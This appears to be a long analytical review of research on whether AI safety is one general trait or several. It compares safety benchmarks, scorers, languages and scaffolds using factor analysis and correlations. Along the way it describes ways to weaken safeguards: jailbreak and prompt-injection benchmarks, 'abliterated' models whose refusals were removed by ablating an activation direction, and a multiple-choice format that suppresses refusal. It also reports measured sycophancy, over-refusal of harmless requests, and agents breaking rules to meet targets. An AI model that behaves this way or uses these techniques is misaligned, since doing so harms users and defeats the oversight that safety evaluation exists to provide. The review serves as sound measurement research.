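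Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their sample is small for 37 behaviours, and some of their supporting statistics are weaker evidence than they look. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of items varies together, was 0.978. But alpha rises with the number of items, and 37 behaviours with an average correlation of only 0.2 would still reach 0.90. Their parallel analysis kept one component because only the first eigenvalue, 22.28, exceeded a threshold of 5.34. A second factor that completely determined five of the behaviours would have an eigenvalue of about 5, so it would fall below that threshold. The study is therefore good evidence of a large common component but much weaker evidence that there are no others.

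A model's scores can also differ across categories despite the common component. Robustness to adversarial attack was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which came first overall, averaged 4.88 in the safety category and 4.03 on robustness.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) looks for a common factor among kinds of harmful request. Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages that covers 18 kinds of harm. They collected ten answers to each prompt in each language from each of 61 model configurations, about 1.9 million answers in total. They treated safety as one-dimensional only if the first eigenvalue was more than three times the second. The ratio was 7.37 on MultiJail and 3.31 on XSafety, a different set of prompts that they ran on 53 of the configurations.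 They call the XSafety result borderline.

Zhang and colleagues compared 61 configurations, but these came from only 16 base models, most of them run at four settings that control the randomness of the output. Two configurations of the same model differed in ability by 0.044 on average, while different models with similar failure rates differed by 0.465. The ability rankings and the language results held up when the analysis was repeated with the 16 base models alone, but that check did not cover the number of factors. There was also only moderate agreement across configurations on which kinds of harm were hardest (0.465 on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is complete).

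### One factor across harms, but not across languages

To separate the causes of failure in different languages, Zhang and colleagues extended the two-parameter formula:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]))

The prompt's discrimination is now α, and its difficulty in English is β. The model's ability in English is θ, and δ is how much its ability in another language differs from θ. The general difficulty of the language is γ, and τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language. If θ were all that mattered about a model, δ would be close to zero and models would tend to have trouble with the same languages.

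The models did not all fail most often in the same languages. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, which fits earlier work that had led researchers to expect the most failures in languages with little training data. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. For the Grok models that don't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

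Misunderstood requests probably don't explain why Grok looked safer in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues found incomprehension in about 2% of its answers in English and three languages with little training data, and correcting for this changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations again failed most in English, but eight fewer of them were Grok and eight more were GPT. Which models fail most in English therefore depends partly on the prompts.

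Some failures came from translation errors in the test. In the Bengali version of one prompt, a request to hot-wire a car was mistranslated as a request to heat one. Only 43% of the answers counted as safe, although explaining how to warm up a car is harmless. Such errors explain some extreme values of τ, but translation quality overall accounted for only about 1% of the variance in τ.

How well a model handles one kind of harm can therefore predict how well it handles another, even though the ranking of models changes with the language. A single score might summarise the harm categories in MultiJail reasonably well but still mislead someone choosing a model for Bengali-speaking users.

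### The evidence for several factors

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied more kinds of behaviour and far more models. They estimated each model's ability separately on eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The one-factor solution also reproduced the correlations between the benchmarks badly, with an error of 0.32 on a standard measure of misfit, where researchers usually want less than 0.06.

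| Factor | Benchmarks | How the answers were scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (negative loading) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity model, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where higher means fewer refusals of harmless requests, correlated with those two at −0.77 and −0.67. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse harmless ones more often too.

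This trade-off is compatible with a single factor, as the invented table showed, but that factor is hard to call safety. The trait claim in its usual form needs a quantity that improves every safety score. Strictness improves one part of safety and worsens another, so a model can be too strict. Averaging the raw scores also mixes the two effects. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged all eight benchmarks without reversing OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation between the parts was only 0.10.

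Truthfulness is a bigger problem for the one-factor view. TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. It shares a truthfulness factor with Do-Not-Answer, and that factor was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01).

The case for exactly three factors is less secure. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed individual prompts instead of benchmark abilities, two factors scored best on a criterion that penalises complexity, but predictions for unseen models improved with a third factor and slightly more with a fourth. They consider the finding of at least two factors robust.

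Another doubt is that each factor in the table has its own scoring method. AdvBench shares a factor with Health-ORSC, the only other benchmark scored by string matching, which looks for particular phrases in an answer, although its plain harmful requests would seem to fit better with HarmBench. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they found that a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. The contextual harm factor could therefore be partly a string-matching factor. Scoring method can't explain the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, since language models judged both.

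Desai and colleagues also tested whether assuming two abilities rather than one improved predictions of held-out answers for pairs of benchmarks. They measured accuracy as the probability of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Assuming two abilities raised this probability by 0.012 for capability benchmarks on the same subject and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks on the same subject. The gain between refusal and over-refusal was 0.062, the largest for any pair of subjects. Part of that gain arises because a single ability in their formula cannot raise one score while lowering another, so the result is compatible with a single strictness factor that does both.

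Capability has a clearer common factor than safety. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. On the eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variance.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of behaviours. Nearly every MultiJail prompt calls for a refusal, so a cautious model will do well across all 18 kinds of harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues would also have found close to one dimension if they had tested only refusal. Based on the correlations above, one component would explain about 85% of the variance in HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. They found other factors because they also included truthfulness and other kinds of test.

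This explanation fits Petrova and Burden's results less well, because they tested honesty, manipulation and many other behaviours besides refusal. Their use of a single judge, Claude Opus 4.5, may have contributed. If it graded partly on a general impression of each model's answers, the grades would rise and fall together even where the behaviours did not. People and the judge usually agreed on the grade, with a correlation of 0.84, but they seldom agreed on the model's specific faults. Grading on a general impression would produce this pattern, but so would vague criteria.

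The choice of models matters as much. Suppose that 53 models fail about 4% of the time in each category and eight models fail about 24% of the time. Within each group, scores in different categories are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 3 points. Across all 61 models, any two categories will still correlate at about 0.84, entirely because of the gap between the groups. The eight non-reasoning Grok configurations may have raised the correlations in the MultiJail results in this way. Petrova and Burden's models also ranged widely, from an average grade of 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Strengths in different areas might be much less closely related among the leading models alone.

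Random variation in the answers can instead lower the share of variance that the first component explains. When Zhang and colleagues simulated scores that depended on one trait, the first component explained 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty. A low percentage can therefore come from noise rather than from several traits. Noise is unlikely to explain the 47% that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, because they estimated each ability from between 200 and 1,318 prompts. It might mean that Petrova and Burden's 60.2%, from about 24 scenarios per behaviour, is too low.

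Small samples can also create patterns that disappear in larger ones. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared scores on two benchmarks, one testing whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in the records of other agents and the other testing whether it carries out harmful tasks itself. The scores correlated at −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but at 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random selections of seven models from those 18 produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Wang and colleagues found too little structure in their data to claim any common factor.

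### Capability as the common factor

Petrova and Burden checked whether their general factor was simply capability. In the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the factor and the index had a correlation of 0.72. The two therefore share 52% of their variance, though with so few models the true figure could plausibly be between about 15% and 78%. Capability is probably a substantial part of their factor, but nobody yet knows how much of the factor is something else.

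In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warned against presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety, the practice named in the title. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score by principal component analysis, then correlated it with safety benchmarks across chat models of the time, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA. But it was −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking conduct in text adventures, and −0.67 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, so more capable models tended to know more about ethics but also to be more sycophantic.

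Later studies of newer models confirm that the relation between capability and safety depends on the behaviour. Desai and colleagues found that scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour fell strongly as capability rose, while scores on one popular bias test correlated more closely with reasoning ability than with other bias tests. Their main results held for models released both before and after October 2024. *PropensityBench* (2025), which pressures models to use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality.

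Wang and colleagues found that capability, measured by tests of academic knowledge, correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they increased the number of models from 21 to 40, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, but the uncertainty was large enough that the relation may not have changed.

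These results make it hard to explain all safety scores by capability, because capability would have to improve some behaviours and worsen others. They also complicate the three-factor result. If TruthfulQA scores still correlate with capability as strongly as they did in 2024, the independence of truthfulness from refusal strictness may partly mean that more capable models are no stricter in refusing than less capable ones.

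### From differences between models to a mechanism inside one

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their eigenvalues that models refuse different kinds of harm "primarily through a shared mechanism", instead of learning a separate circuit for each topic. But the eigenvalues describe how models differ from one another, so they can't show how any one model works. The paper also cites experiments that found a direction for refusal inside several models, which are the right kind of evidence for this claim.

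Safe behaviours could rise and fall together across models even if each had its own mechanism. In a hypothetical case, four developers each build a model whose refusal mechanisms for fraud, hate and weapons share no parts. Each developer uses the same number of training examples in all three domains, but some developers use many more than others.

| Developer | Examples per domain | Fraud refusals | Hate refusals | Weapons refusals |
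|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1,000 | 52% | 55% | 50% |
| X | 3,000 | 66% | 63% | 68% |
| Y | 10,000 | 79% | 82% | 78% |
| Z | 30,000 | 93% | 90% | 94% |

Refusal rates in every pair of domains correlate at 0.96 or more across the models, and one component explains about 99% of the variance. Yet removing the fraud mechanism from Z's model would make its fraud refusals collapse and leave the other two rates at 90% and 94%. The common factor is the developer's training budget, which is outside the models.

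Petrova and Burden concede that their factor could have arisen because developers apply similar training to many objectives. Wang and colleagues found signs that the developer matters. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for about 34% of the differences in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and about 57% of the differences in how they ranked on resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards. Both figures are rough because few developers had more than a handful of models in the comparison.

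The absence of a general factor also doesn't rule out a single refusal mechanism within each model. Suppose every model has one, like the imagined Model C. If skill at recognising fraud is unrelated across models to skill at recognising weapons requests, the scores will still show no general factor.

Psychologists addressed much of this question in the debate over intelligence. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern of correlations Spearman attributed to general intelligence could arise without it. Suppose a mind has 100 small, independent elements and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 elements, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. All the tests will correlate positively, even though no element is used in all of them. In a language model, the elements might be small habits, such as noticing deceit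 or a request for exact quantities, that combine differently in different domains.

In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas and colleagues proposed another way that abilities could become correlated. In their model, abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges vocabulary. In a simplified version with two abilities, each equals its own independent starting level plus half the other ability. The two end up correlated at 0.8 without a common cause. Safety training could have the same effect if learning to recognise scams helped a model recognise blackmail, and vice versa. Improvements would then spread between domains during training, but there would be no central safety mechanism to find or remove.

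*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that a factor that explains differences between people need not correspond to anything that operates within each person, and that researchers need separate evidence about individuals to show that it does. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones because they have practised more, but any one typist who speeds up will make more errors. Similarly, developers with better training data might produce models that refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, even if making any one of those models stricter increased both kinds of refusal.

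Evidence about individual models has to come from changing them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) comes closer to providing it by measuring how eight behaviours shifted when researchers fine-tuned models on various datasets. One component explained 77.5% of the variance in the shifts, and all eight behaviours had positive loadings. Deception and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fitted the common pattern least well. Because the shifts happened within models, differences between developers' original training budgets can't produce them directly. But some datasets may do more damage than others, and a very harmful one could weaken eight separate mechanisms at once.

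A sharper test is to change one behaviour inside a model and see whether related ones change with it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports such a test on agreeing with a user's mistaken claim and praising the user heavily, which people usually treat as one behaviour. The two had separable internal representations, and the experimenters could change either without changing the other.

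## How far a safety score depends on the test

Any correlation between safety scores depends on the tests as well as the models. A tester chooses the prompts, the way to present them to the model, and the scorer, and could reasonably have chosen differently. Researchers have begun to vary these choices to see how much scores and rankings change.

### What published scores average

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. For each language, the official test gives a chatbot 12,000 unpublished prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard. A group of judge models then classifies each answer by whether it violates the benchmark's standard. MLCommons publishes an overall grade and one for each hazard.

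Most of these grades compare a system with a reference. MLCommons makes the reference by combining the two best-performing small open-weight models, according to *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, its page of results for French. A system gets "Very Good" for fewer than half as many violations as the reference, "Good" for 0.5 to 1.5 times as many, "Fair" for 1.5 to 3 times as many and "Poor" for more than that. If a chatbot gives violating answers 2.5% of the time and the reference does so 2% of the time, the chatbot is "Good". If better small models later bring the reference down to 1%, the same chatbot becomes "Fair". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed standard of under 0.1% violations, and a system that refused everything would meet it. MLCommons warns that a good grade doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness.

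HELM Safety, which Stanford researchers first released in 2024, averages a model's scores on five existing benchmarks and also lists each score separately. Three of the benchmarks consist of harmful or hostile prompts, one tests social bias, and one mainly tests over-refusal. Over-refusal counts for one fifth of the overall score because the collection has five benchmarks.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) covers 335 narrowly defined risks, with two prompts for each in four languages. A judge model gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. Each risk has the same number of prompts, so subjects divided into more risks count for more in the overall score. Mistral Large scored 0.17 overall, but its unweighted average across the 43 published categories is 0.12. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, but those scores describe the filters on their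 makers' services, which blocked every prompt before the models could respond.

### The same answers under different scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effect of the prompts from that of the scorer. They chose five benchmarks that might be expected to agree, because all five take their harm categories from the usage policies of large AI companies. They gave all five sets of prompts to 13 open-weight models, recorded one answer to each prompt from each model, and graded every answer with all five scorers. This produced 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer, five of which were the benchmarks as released. Because the scorers graded identical answers, any difference between their results on the same prompts came from the scoring.

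The differences were sometimes enormous. The table gives the approximate unsafe rates for one set of prompts, from the benchmark ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it treats as unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial compliance against policy | 29% |
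| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated nearly everything unsafe on the other prompts too. Its judge, ChatGLM2-6B, is a small model from 2023. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left this scorer out when they ranked the models because it hardly distinguished between them.

Unsafe rates in the study varied more when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed the same (median standard deviation 0.155) than when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed the same (0.099). For example, the standard deviation would be 0.155 if four scorers rated 20%, 30%, 45% and 55% of the same answers unsafe. But the scorer mattered more than the prompts for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive (p = 0.05). They also changed the judge, rubric and threshold together, so they can't say which of the three caused the variation.

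Scorers agreed most on the StrongREJECT prompts, which ask for specific information that a reader can check, and least on the HarmEval prompts, which were selected for toxic wording. The JailbreakBench scorer's results varied least across prompt sets. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict standard, but the results of a scorer that finds few answers unsafe also have less room to vary.

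A harsher scorer can raise every model's unsafe rate without changing the models' order, so the study also compared ranks. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models. Two "abliterated" models, whose refusals had been suppressed by removing a direction from their activations, were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle changed rank much more. One fine-tuned for finance had ranks spanning nine positions, and a medical model's spanned six.

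We would expect part of this pattern from any set of imperfect tests, because models with similar scores swap places easily and a model at the top or bottom can move in only one direction. But most practical choices are between models in the middle. These benchmarks can reliably identify a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but they are much less reliable for choosing between two ordinary models.

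New prompts can also change how models rank when the judge stays the same. Naphade used one judge to score models on the English prompts from *AIR-BENCH Live* and those from its 2024 predecessor. Kimi K2 scored 0.81 on the old prompts and 0.62 on the new ones, and fell from fourth to ninth among 14 models.

### Convergent and discriminant correlation

If two benchmarks both measure how safely models handle privacy, they should rank models similarly. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter test in 1959. Scores for one trait from different methods should agree more closely than scores for different traits from the same method. Otherwise, the method may be influencing the scores more than the trait is.

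Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied this test to ten harm categories by correlating the models' ranks. The convergent correlation compares the same harm on different benchmarks, and the discriminant correlation compares different harms on the same benchmark.

| Harm | Convergent | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
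| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Fraud passes the test by only 0.029, which means little with 13 models. Both of its correlations are high, which is more informative. A model that ranked as unsafe on fraud in one benchmark usually ranked as unsafe on fraud in the others, and on other harms as well. A general tendency to refuse would produce this result, and the abliterated models probably strengthened it by widening the gap between the safest and least safe models. So although the benchmarks rank models similarly on fraud, there is little evidence that they measure anything specific to it.

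Models' privacy rankings agree poorly across benchmarks. A model's rank on privacy in one benchmark predicts its rank on hate or fraud in that benchmark better than its rank on privacy in another. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the answers that divided the scorers most and found many borderline cases. For example, a model might explain how data breaches expose private information without giving usable steps. Some scorers penalised the explanation, while others looked for actionable detail. They also matched categories by name, so two sets of "privacy" prompts may cover rather different things.

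### The software around the model

Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, software that calls the model several times and combines the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and in three scaffolds. The first scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The second had another copy of the model criticise the model's answer. The third, called map-reduce, split a question into parts, gave the parts to separate calls and merged the replies. The tests produced 60,112 scored answers and covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

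The first two scaffolds lowered the average safety rate by less than a percentage point, from 75.9% to about 75%. Map-reduce lowered it to 68.6%, partly because most of the questions were multiple-choice and the calls that worked on the parts almost never saw the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for five of the models, four recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

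Averaging across models also hid opposite effects. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Gringras emphasises that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5%. But much of the 15.1% is due to some tests being harder than others. With no scaffold, the models gave acceptable answers to about 34% of the sycophancy questions and 84% of the truthfulness questions. A harder test lowers every model's score but doesn't necessarily change their ranking. Two smaller figures are more relevant to ranking models. Differences between models explained 1.5% of the variation, and the tendency of particular models to do better on particular benchmarks explained 1.9%.

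Gringras also estimated a generalizability coefficient, G. This is the share of the variation in models' average scores that would persist if the tester replaced the benchmarks and scaffolds with others of the same general kind:

G = (variance of stable differences between models) / (that variance + variance due to the choice of tests)

The estimate was 0.251. If this were the true value, a tester who built a second average from different benchmarks and scaffolds could expect it to correlate with the first at about 0.25. The stable differences had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, and the choice of tests added about three times as much variance.

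However, the estimate rests on five models, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be useless or very good. Leaving out sycophancy raised G to 0.58, and G was 0.00 before Gringras excluded faulty records. He concludes that model release decisions shouldn't be based on such an average. That is reasonable, since important decisions shouldn't rest on an untested measure, but the result doesn't show that the average is unreliable.

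### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Safety scores were about 5 points higher in open-ended form for bias and truthfulness, and nearly 20 points higher for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic on the multiple-choice questions, scoring 57.1% to Claude Opus 4.6's 42.1%, but Opus led on the open-ended ones, 75.0% to 60.0%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model graded the open-ended ones, so the difference in scoring method could account for some of the change.

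Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found a sign that a question's format also affects what happens inside a model. They gave two small models questions about hazardous knowledge in open-ended and multiple-choice form. The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions and almost none of the multiple-choice ones. In multiple-choice form, they chose the right option about as often for questions they refused in open-ended form as for questions they answered.

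In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models, the multiple-choice prompts produced activations that pointed much less along the refusal direction. Ablating the components that contribute most to choosing a letter slightly restored the tendency to refuse. The evidence from the other model, Qwen3-8B, was weak, so the mechanism may not be general. Whatever the mechanism, the behaviour matters for interpreting scores. A multiple-choice test of this kind measures what a model knows, so the score might barely change if a developer made the model far more or far less willing to share that knowledge.

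### Four tests of agents

Agents offer more ways to fail than chatbots do, and scores for them are harder to reconcile. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target. Four of the twelve models show the range of unsafe rates:

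| | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. The coefficient was 0.10, so the rankings agreed slightly less than four random rankings would on average (0.25). A coefficient of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of rankings.

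That figure is less striking than it looks. It covers eleven models, because Llama 4 Maverick didn't finish AgentHarm. Ten of them scored zero on InjecAgent and the other failed one case in fifty, so that benchmark contributed almost nothing to the ranking. In effect, Li and colleagues compared three tests of different behaviours and found no common ranking of the models.

### What a small panel can establish

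Studies of this kind seldom include more than about 20 models, and correlations from so few are very imprecise. Wang and colleagues, for example, found an apparent trade-off between two agent benchmarks that disappeared when they added models. Their first correlation, −0.64 from seven models, is compatible with a true value from about −0.94 to +0.22, and their second, +0.02 from 18 models, with one from about −0.45 to +0.48. The larger set of models therefore gives no reason to believe in a trade-off, but it does not show that the two scores are unrelated. Leaving out each developer's models in turn changed the second estimate to between −0.22 and +0.39. Researchers would need about 100 models to estimate a correlation near zero to within 0.2 either way, and more if many of the models came from the same few developers.

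Even a small panel of models can refute the claim that any reasonable agent benchmark will put models in the same order, because one well-measured reversal is enough. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower unsafe rate than Grok 4.20 on AgentHarm (95% intervals of 2–16% and 60–84%) but a higher one on AgentDojo (98–100% and 34–46%). Testing few models makes a correlation between benchmarks uncertain, but a comparison of two models can still be precise if each is tested on enough prompts.

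### Several dimensions or poor instruments

Two safety tests may disagree because the models have different strengths or because one of the tests is bad. Either would produce low correlations between tests of different behaviours. Comparing tests of the same behaviour helps distinguish the two causes, because those should agree if the tests are sound.

Some safety tests do agree with each other. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a test of whether models answer forbidden questions when the user tries to talk them out of their safeguards. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, and their scores correlated at 0.72 across 19 models after an adjustment for academic knowledge, though the interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97). R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, had no clear relation to the forbidden-question test, so recognising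 harm and declining to cause it may well be separate abilities.

Li and colleagues also found that four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, including a bank and a travel agency, ranked models in much the same order. This agreement makes random error an unlikely cause of AgentDojo's unusual ranking, but it doesn't rule out a fault that all the workplaces share, such as an unrepresentative style of attack.

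The disagreement between the two prompt-injection tests is harder to explain. GPT-5.4 failed every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. A difference in difficulty alone would leave the models in the same order, but Llama 4 Maverick did clearly worse than GPT-5.4 on InjecAgent and slightly better on AgentDojo. Either resistance to prompt injection is more than one thing, or at least one of the tests measures something else.

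Other faults are easy to see when someone checks how a test is scored. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this beat five of 21 models, even though all of them could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. AgentHarm counts a harmful task that the agent tried and failed to complete as safe, which may flatter weak models. When Gringras first compared commercial scaffolds on a factual test, a scoring program counted the pronoun "I" as an answer option, which widened a gap of 15 points to 48.

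Careful testers can show that a safety test responds to something real. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), one model plays a user, a second responds and a third grades the conversation. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with abliterated versions on eight Norwegian scenarios. When the user and judge were reasonably capable models, a random run of an ordinary model outscored one of its abliterated version at least 89% of the time. The tested model had the largest effect on the scores, but the simulated user and the judge each had about half as large an effect. They argue that a harsh judge lowers both models' scores, so its effect largely cancels out in a comparison, whereas a different simulated user can change which model looks better. They therefore treat any change of scenarios, user, judge or rubric as creating a new test.

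How much each of the two explanations applies depends on the kind of safety. For plainly harmful requests about fraud or physical harm, the tests give different scores for how unsafe a model is but mostly rank models in the same order, so there is probably one underlying tendency measured on badly aligned scales. For privacy, political campaigning and hate, the tests are too inconsistent to show whether models have separate strengths. The differences between misuse, prompt injection and rule-breaking are more likely to be real, because they are large and fit the different demands of the tasks. Even if better tests agreed, that wouldn't show that they predict harm. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 agent benchmarks and report that nobody has validated the results against data from real incidents.

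## How one model's safety varies with subject, language and situation

Even a perfect test might find that a model gives far more unsafe answers about surveillance than about fraud. Surveillance may be harder for every model, or this model may have a weakness that others lack. In the first of two invented examples, both models' unsafe rates are 40 points higher on surveillance:

| | Fraud | Surveillance |
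|---|---|---|
| **Model P** | 10% | 50% |
| **Model Q** | 20% | 60% |

P is safer on both subjects, and anyone who knew about the 40 points could work out a model's second rate from its first. In the second example, the two surveillance rates have changed places:

| | Fraud | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| **Model P** | 10% | 60% |
| **Model Q** | 20% | 50% |

The averages are still 15% for fraud and 55% for surveillance, but P is now safer on fraud and Q on surveillance. Statisticians call this an interaction. Safety is domain-conditional in the strict sense when the models' safety ranking, or the effect of training, changes with the domain. If P is Q after a further round of training, that training halved the unsafe rate on fraud and raised it on surveillance. Anthropic found a similar pattern when it compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5. Opus 5.5 was safer on biological weapons but less safe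 on surveillance and influence operations.

To measure an interaction, split each unsafe rate into four parts:

u(m, d) = μ + α(m) + β(d) + γ(m, d)

μ is the overall average, α(m) is how far model m's average lies from it, β(d) is how far domain d's average lies from it, and γ(m, d) is whatever remains. In the first table, γ is zero everywhere. In the second, both models average 35%, so α is zero, and γ is either +5 or −5 percentage points in every cell. Under the trait claim, each domain has its own difficulty, so a large β is not evidence against the claim, though a large γ may be.

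The size of the interaction γ depends on the units, so a nonzero γ may not show that safety is domain-specific. Suppose P's unsafe rates on two subjects are 10% and 50%, and Q's are 25% and 75%. The gap between them grows from 15 points to 25, but Q's odds of an unsafe answer (the chance of an unsafe answer divided by the chance of a safe one) are three times P's on both subjects, so the interaction disappears when safety is measured in odds. No such change of units can undo a reversal in which model is safer, so reversals are better evidence that safety is domain-specific.

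### Seven ethical domains

Bugaud tested whether safety carries over from one subject to another. He wrote 20 scenarios in each of seven domains and turned each scenario into two prompts, one asking the model to identify a harm and recommend protections, and the other asking it to help commit the harm. Five open-weight models answered each prompt three times, for a total of 4,200 interactions. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with.

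| | Trafficking | Corruption | Environmental crime | Elections | Labour abuse | Science fraud | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3** | 5 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 52 |
| **Qwen 3** | 7 | 15 | 27 | 22 | 50 | 67 | 92 |
| **Gemma 3** | 8 | 10 | 32 | 17 | 57 | 93 | 93 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 27 | 38 | 37 | 35 | 50 | 75 | 92 |
| **Mistral Nemo** | 27 | 38 | 28 | 48 | 72 | 88 | 100 |
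| **Average** | 14.7 | 21.7 | 24.7 | 25.0 | 49.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 |

The domain averages span 71 points, from human trafficking to the design of surveillance systems. Bugaud concludes that the variation is too large for a single safety score per model. But most of the variation arises because the same domains tend to be difficult across models. Differences between domains account for about 71% of the variance among the 35 rates, differences between models for 22%, and the interaction between domain and model for only 7%. The model and domain averages together predict the individual rates with a typical error of about 8 points.

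Even that 7% probably overstates how much the models differ in kind. Each rate comes from only 20 scenarios, so chance could produce errors of several points. The additive formula also predicts an impossible compliance rate of −11% for Llama on trafficking, so part of the 7% comes from working in percentage points.

Of the five models, Llama had the lowest compliance rate in all seven domains. The clearest reversal in ranking was between Gemma and DeepSeek. Gemma complied 28 percentage points less often than DeepSeek on corruption but 18 points more often on science fraud. Gemma also graded the answers, including its own, though a second judge agreed with it on about 95% of a sample that included all the models except Llama.

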